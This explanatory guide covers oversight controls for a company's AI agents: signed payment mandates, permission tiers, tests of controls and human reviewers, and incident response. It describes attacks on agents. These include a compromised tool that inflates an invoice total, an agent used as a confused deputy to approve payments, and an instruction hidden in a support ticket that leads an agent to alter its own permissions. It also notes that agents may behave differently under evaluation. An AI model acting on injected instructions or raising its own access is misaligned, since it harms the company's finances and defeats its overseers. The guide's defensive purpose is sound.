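Suppose Orrin's office manager wants an agent to buy printer paper each month. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work like this:

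1. The agent writes two "open" mandates with the manager's limits, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. A separate program with no language model, called the trusted surface, shows her the limits, and she signs.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this one purchase. They contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's statement, so nobody can reuse them for a different basket.
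5. The service that supplies payment credentials checks the mandate for the payment and gives the agent a credential to pay with.
6. The shop checks the mandate for the goods, and its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this purchase. The shop returns a signed receipt for the goods and the processor returns one for the payment.

If the manager is present, she can skip the open mandates and sign the exact purchase herself. This resembles dynamic linking, except that her signature also covers the goods.

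The protocol treats an agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must do all the checking, as it does for Orrin's password resets.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can sign, including permitted payees, a range for each amount, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, and the dates between which it may do so. If the manager set a maximum of $100 a purchase and $1,000 in total, splitting a large purchase into smaller payments would not get around the total limit, provided that whoever checks the budget adds each new payment to the earlier ones.

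AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't use one mandate for several baskets. But a misled agent might break that rule, so the services that check mandates need their own records.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. Payment amounts are in whole cents, so 27999 means $279.99. The amount limit is also defined in cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50, and the example budget is 1000.00. If one program wrote a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another read the number as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000. Any company that tries the protocol should test this with a purchase just above the limit.

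#### How far the protocols have got

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, as it announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The alliance is writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard contributed. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence.

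AP2 was still at version 0.2 in late August 2026. A month earlier, Lumar (2026), which assesses how ready websites are for agents, had classed AP2's adoption as early pilots and found no verified production use by third parties.

The card industry is also working on the problem of running totals. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase can look proper to the shop and the bank, even when the fourth takes the month's spending over the limit. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, proposes shared services that would let the parties to a payment look up the shopper's instructions. EMVCo (2026) released this as a draft framework on 1 September and took comments until the end of that month, so it is further from use than AP2.

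None of this suits Orrin's accounts-payable agent yet, because the agent pays invoices by bank transfer after the goods arrive, whereas an AP2 purchase starts at a shop's checkout. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the initial version supports methods such as credit and debit cards, and puts real-time bank transfers on the roadmap. Orrin could try AP2 for shop purchases such as printer paper. To pay suppliers, it can use the same idea of signed limits that ordinary code checks, which its policy decision point and single-use credentials already provide.

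### A compromised tool in procurement

In the hypothetical procurement attack discussed earlier, from guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker used a minor tool to approve payments. The table lists the steps of that attack, starting with the company's first mistake, and shows where Orrin's controls would stop it.

| Step in the attack | Control that would stop it | What the control would do at Orrin |
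|---|---|---|
| To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. | Permission limits by task | The agent can read orders and prepare payments. It can't edit contracts or release money. |
| The company checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. | A policy decision point that checks every call | A permission that Orrin withdrew at 11:00 no longer works at 11:01. |
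| Other agents come to trust whatever this agent produces. | Comparison with independent records | A payment needs an order from purchasing and a delivery record from the warehouse, whatever another agent reports. |
| An attacker takes over a low-risk tool and inherits the agent's rights. | A list of reviewed tool versions; credentials that the agent never holds | Orrin blocks a changed version. If the attacker controls the approved version, the tool still has no payment credential to steal. |
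| The attacker sends requests that an ordinary user could not make, using the agent as a confused deputy. | A check of the requester's rights | The call fails if it names nobody, or names someone who lacks the right. |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. | Tier 4 prohibitions; release by a person | Both attempts fail and alert the security team. The clerk sees only payments that passed the earlier checks. |
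| The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. | Records of the requester and the documents read | An investigator can see that no employee asked for the change. |

The earliest control, limiting the agent's permissions, is the most effective. If the agent had never had the right to change contracts or approve payments, the attacker would have gained few useful permissions. Authenticating the agent would not have helped at any step, because its key was genuine throughout.

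The check on the requester's rights would not stop an attacker who waited until an accounts clerk started the morning's run. Orrin would then rely on the purchase orders, the running totals and the treasury clerk.

Human release could also fail if the clerk relied on the agent's summary. Suppose the compromised tool is the one that turns PDF invoices into text. It could give the agent a total of $31,000, the full value of the order, for a $9,000 invoice. The order and the delivery record would both support the larger sum, so the clerk would have to open the original PDF to find the error. Orrin's approval page therefore shows the PDF beside the order. Even if the clerk missed the error, the extra $22,000 would go to Halden's usual account, and Orrin could ask for a credit.

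## Testing the tiers and revising them

Before either agent goes live, Orrin tries to get past its own controls in a copy of its systems. The copy holds invented employees and suppliers but uses the real rules and time limits.

### Acceptance tests before launch

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the wrong person | Signs in as Leo, passes the step-up, and sends a call to reset Ruth's password | The policy decision point refuses, because Leo doesn't own the account. Ruth's old password still works. |
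| Expired approval | Obtains both approvals to add Hanna to Payroll-Admin, then delays the call for 90 seconds | The directory rejects the credential, which expired after 60 seconds. Hanna has to ask again. |
| Argument changed after approval | Removes the end date from Hanna's approved request | The policy decision point finds the mismatch and refuses. The group stays unchanged. |
| Call outside the scope | Uses the accounts-payable agent's credential to edit a supplier's bank details | The finance system refuses, and the security team gets an alert. |
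| Absent approver | Leaves a request unanswered | The request goes to Colin's deputy after four working hours and expires after eight. |
| Unavailable policy decision point | Switches it off and sends a payment | The finance system prepares nothing. Staff take over password resets. |

A script sends these calls instead of the agent. If the tester asked the agent to reset Ruth's password and the model refused, the test would appear to pass even though no call had reached the control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn in their guidance that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

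In each test, the tester first confirms that a valid request succeeds, then changes one thing and resubmits it. Otherwise, a refusal caused by a mistyped group name could be mistaken for one caused by an expired approval, and a system that refused everything would pass all six tests. The tester also checks the directory or finance system itself, because a program can report an error after the change has gone through.

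Fixed rules should give the same answer every time, so one run of each test is usually enough until somebody changes the rules. Timing faults are an exception. Orrin sends pairs of simultaneous payments several hundred times to check that they can't both use the last of a daily limit.

### Testing the reviewers

The acceptance tests don't measure how often the treasury clerk refuses a bad payment. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but Orrin needs its own figure. It can get one by mixing harmless test requests in with the real ones.

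Many airports test baggage screeners this way. The X-ray system adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and gives immediate feedback. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport and compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also found more of the real items. But screeners scored higher on the images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items, so a 90% score on the images doesn't mean that a screener finds 90% of real threats.

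Orrin shows the treasury clerk a false payment request about once every two working days, at random times, among some 24 real requests a day. Each false request imitates a known kind of fraud or error, such as an invoice whose PDF shows a smaller total than the payment. It exists only on the approval page, with no call or credential behind it, so approving it has no effect. The page reveals the test once the clerk decides or starts a query, before the clerk can ring a real supplier about an invented invoice.

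After 60 working days the clerk has seen 30 tests. Suppose the clerk refused 27, or 90%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because 30 is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the likely range, is:

*(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *r* is the share refused (0.9), *n* is the number of tests (30), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 74% to 97%. If the clerk had refused 90 of 100 tests, it would be about 83% to 94%.

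Whether thirty tests are enough depends on the decision. Using the earlier invented figures, Orrin's $25,000 boundary for tier 3 suits a clerk who refuses about 21% of harmful payments. If the clerk refuses 74%, reviews pay for themselves on payments above about $7,000, and if the clerk refuses 97%, above about $5,400. Even if the clerk catches real frauds only half as often as test ones, reviews pay for themselves above about $11,600, so Orrin should lower the boundary if it can find the reviewing time. A score of 6 out of 30 would leave the right boundary much less certain, because the interval would be 9.5% to 37.3% and the boundary could be anywhere from $14,000 to $55,000.

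Colin sees too few access requests to get a useful individual score. One test a month gives 12 a year, and even if he refused all 12, the confidence interval for his refusal rate would extend down to 76%. Orrin therefore pools the results of all its access approvers.

The tests also affect how well the clerk spots bad requests. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and the tests raise the share of bad requests from perhaps 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50. This may keep the clerk alert, which is one reason airports run such tests, but the score then measures how well the clerk does when expecting to be tested.

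Invented errors may also be easier to spot than the agent's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer and the system fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose Orrin reuses 20 of the agent's past mistakes as tests and the clerk misses six, or 30%, compared with 10% of the invented errors. The ratio is 3, although with so few tests that could be chance. One possible cause is that the clerk reads the agent's conclusion before looking at the invoice. Orrin could hide the conclusion until the clerk has compared the documents.

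#### Cost and fairness

Thirty tests would cost only $1,050 if each took half an hour to write and five minutes of the clerk's time, both at $60 an hour. The larger risk is that clerks will feel tricked, or start refusing legitimate payments to protect their scores.

Judging individuals on small samples is also unfair. If one clerk catches 90% of tests in the long run and another catches 80%, the weaker clerk still has about an 18% chance of matching or beating the stronger one over 30 tests each. Buser and colleagues recommend that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflect real differences between people before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. At their airport, this took 214 tests per screener in an average half-year. Orrin's clerk would need about 20 months to see that many, though the number Orrin needs depends on how much its clerks differ.

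Orrin tells approvers about the tests and shows them their own results, but it doesn't use the scores for pay or discipline. When someone scores low, it first examines the job. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. A clerk who scores low with three minutes for each payment may need more time.

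### What to watch in service

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate and decision time, by tier | Habitual approval, if a clerk approves nearly everything within seconds | A high approval rate alone proves little, because most requests are good |
| Permissions granted but unused | Access that Orrin can remove | Some tasks, such as the year-end pay run, happen once a year |
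| Refusals later overturned | Rules or reviewers that block good work | A persistent fraudster may also get a refusal overturned |
| Actions that ran without a required check | A way around the policy decision point | The count is too low if it comes from the agent's own log |
| Time to cut off an agent | How long misuse could continue after somebody notices it | A drill at midday doesn't show what happens at night |

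AWS advises companies to record when each request went out and when the reviewer answered, look for signs of reviewer fatigue, and adjust the tier thresholds. Orrin also records when the reviewer opened the page, because otherwise a request that Colin ignored for two hours and then approved in five seconds would look like a careful decision.

Orrin previously had to assume the share of good payments that the clerk wrongly refuses, but can now estimate it from overturned refusals. If the clerk refuses 12 of 480 payments in a month and nine of them later prove to be good, the clerk wrongly refused about 1.9% of the good payments, close to the 2% in the review formula. The other three payments deserve investigation because they passed every earlier check.

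The number of actions that ran without a required check should be zero. Each night a program compares the changes recorded by the directory and the finance system with the policy decision point's decisions. Orrin treats any unmatched change as a security incident.

### When an action should change tier

An action moves up a tier when its rating rises or when a check turns out to be weaker than Orrin assumed. For example, if someone connects the Pricing-Read group to a new application that also shows customers' bank details, joining the group moves from tier 2 to tier 3 because it now gives access to more sensitive data. Confirmed misuse also moves an action up, at least until Orrin has found the cause. An action can move down if Orrin removes the sensitive data, or if a reliable automatic check means human review is no longer worth the reviewers' time.

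Some companies seem to have become more cautious about letting agents change live systems. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that already allowed some of these changes on automated checks alone, or was preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The drop is large for one month and may partly reflect different respondents.

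#### Widening autonomy in phases

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent more access and autonomy in stages, and reducing both after failures. In the first phase, Orrin's accounts-payable agent drafts payments and the accounts clerk checks each one. In the second phase, it prepares payments of up to $1,000 to known suppliers, and in the third, the limit rises to $25,000.

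Suppose the clerk checks 300 drafts and finds no errors. The agent's true error rate could still be about 1%, since an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. If payments in the second phase average $500 and an error loses the whole amount, a 1% error rate costs an average of $5 a payment. That is about the price of a review, so Orrin can reasonably start the second phase. Payments in the third phase average $5,000, so limiting the average loss to $5 with the same confidence would take 3,000 payments without an error. Even that record would only measure the risk of ordinary mistakes and not the risk of attacks.

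#### When the agent changes

A new model may make different mistakes on the same invoices. A new tool adds actions, and a newly connected agent may act on records that nobody used before. For example, if a new agent ordered a replacement whenever the service-desk agent marked a laptop as broken, a label that used to be harmless would trigger a purchase.

Shajari argues that an agent shouldn't automatically keep its authority after such a change just because it has the same name and credentials. Relevant changes also include those to prompts, configuration, stored memory and learned skills, so an agent that remembers past conversations can change without anyone installing an update.

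Re-rating everything after each change would be slow, and people would start to avoid it. Shajari proposes recording what each permission depends on and re-examining only what the change affects. For the laptop agent, Orrin re-rates every action whose results the new agent reads. For a new model, it reruns the tests and returns the agent to an earlier phase. It also keeps the previous version so it can switch back if the vendor still offers that model.

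### The first hour after suspected misuse

At 10:20 one morning, Ines gets an alert that the service-desk agent has tried to change its own permissions. In the previous half hour it has added six people to Pricing-Read.

1. At 10:21 she suspends the agent in the registry, so the token service issues it no more tokens and the policy decision point refuses its calls. She also revokes its certificate and current tokens. Shutting down the agent's program would not be enough, because a thief who had copied its key could continue from another machine.
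2. At 10:25 she stops its queued actions, including scheduled jobs and calls that are waiting for approval. She raises the version number attached to the agent's authority, so that approvals from before the alert no longer work.
3. At 10:30 she traces the work it passed on. Two of the licence agent's tasks have tokens that name the service-desk agent in the nested `act` field, and she suspends both. She also checks which agents read records it had changed, because a false record can mislead another agent without any delegation.
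4. At 10:45 she starts undoing the changes, using the directory's own history. She removes all six people from the group, then restores two whose original messages asked for access. She also checks which price lists the other four opened.

By 11:20 she has found the cause, an instruction hidden in an old support ticket. Mei's staff handle password resets while the agent is off. After Orrin repeats the acceptance tests, the agent goes back into service with tier 1 actions only.

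The order changes for payments. The treasury clerk freezes the release queue and calls the bank while Ines is still suspending the agent, because a thief may move the money on within minutes. Suspending the agent doesn't stop payments it has already queued.

Orrin rehearses this every quarter, sometimes at night, and measures the time from the alert to the last successful call. Anyone on the security team may suspend an agent, but restarting one takes both Mei and Ines.

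### How many organisations do this

The best survey evidence comes from ISACA, although it sells training and credentials in AI governance. Its 2026 poll drew more than 3,400 responses from people in IT audit, security, privacy and related work. *The AI security gap* reports that only 12% had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that another 39% didn't know whether they had a documented process.

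In the poll's first results, ISACA (2026) found that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Some of the 56% may work for organisations where somebody else knows. People approved most AI actions in advance at 36% of respondents' organisations. That figure is a poor measure of good practice, since a company with sensible tiers would send only a small share of actions to a person for approval.

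*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a smaller survey specifically about agents, with 228 responses collected by the Cloud Security Alliance. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. For high-impact actions, 53% of respondents used human approval or review, 59% used policy restrictions, and 32% used checks while the agent was running. Only 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. Many would also have trouble tracing an agent's work, since 68% couldn't very clearly distinguish its actions from a person's.

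EY, a consultancy, and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Only 6% reported having monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, while 41% said they let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*.

All these figures depend on what respondents believe about their own organisations, and a question's wording can change the answer a great deal. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers described in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.
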